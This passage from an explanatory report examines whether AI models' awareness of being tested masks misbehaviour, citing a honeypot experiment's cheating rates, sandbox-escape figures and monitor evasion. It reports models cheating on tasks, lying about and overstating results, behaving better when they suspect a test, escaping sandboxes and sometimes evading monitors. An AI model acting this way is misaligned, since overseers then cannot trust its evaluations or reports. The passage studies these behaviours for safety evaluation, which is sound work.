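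peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.) The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and compared results with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
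|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so openly labeling the test would have doubled the apparent progress. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

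Anthropic has evidence that test awareness hid little misbehavior in earlier models. Leike writes that the company found and removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding most of the misbehavior, reducing awareness should have raised the measured rate. For the next version, *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some bad behavior, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect elsewhere.

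Models' awareness of being tested has grown since then. Both 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. cheema objects that the company's system card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or even in which direction. Transformer raises the same concern about GPT-6 Astra, which may have behaved well partly to pass OpenAI's tests.

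The formula roughly estimates how much of the sandbox improvement test awareness could explain. In the most suspicious case, a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, so w is zero and the measured rate is (1 − a) × u. Between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the share of audit transcripts in which test awareness affected a choice rose from 35 to 43 percent. If u stayed the same, that increase would reduce measured misbehavior by only about 12 percent, but sandbox escapes fell by 85 percent. Awareness could explain the entire drop only if the share had reached about 90 percent in the sandbox test.

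This favors the optimistic reading, although the awareness figures come from a different test. A weakened sandbox that a model usually has to escape to succeed may be easier to recognize as a test than an audit scenario, and Anthropic's tools may miss some awareness. Rerunning the sandbox scenarios with awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did with its audits of Opus 4.6, would give a better answer.

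Developers can also look for misbehavior in real use. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. The resulting records avoid the artificial settings of a test, but they omit whatever the monitors miss, and Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers tell it to.
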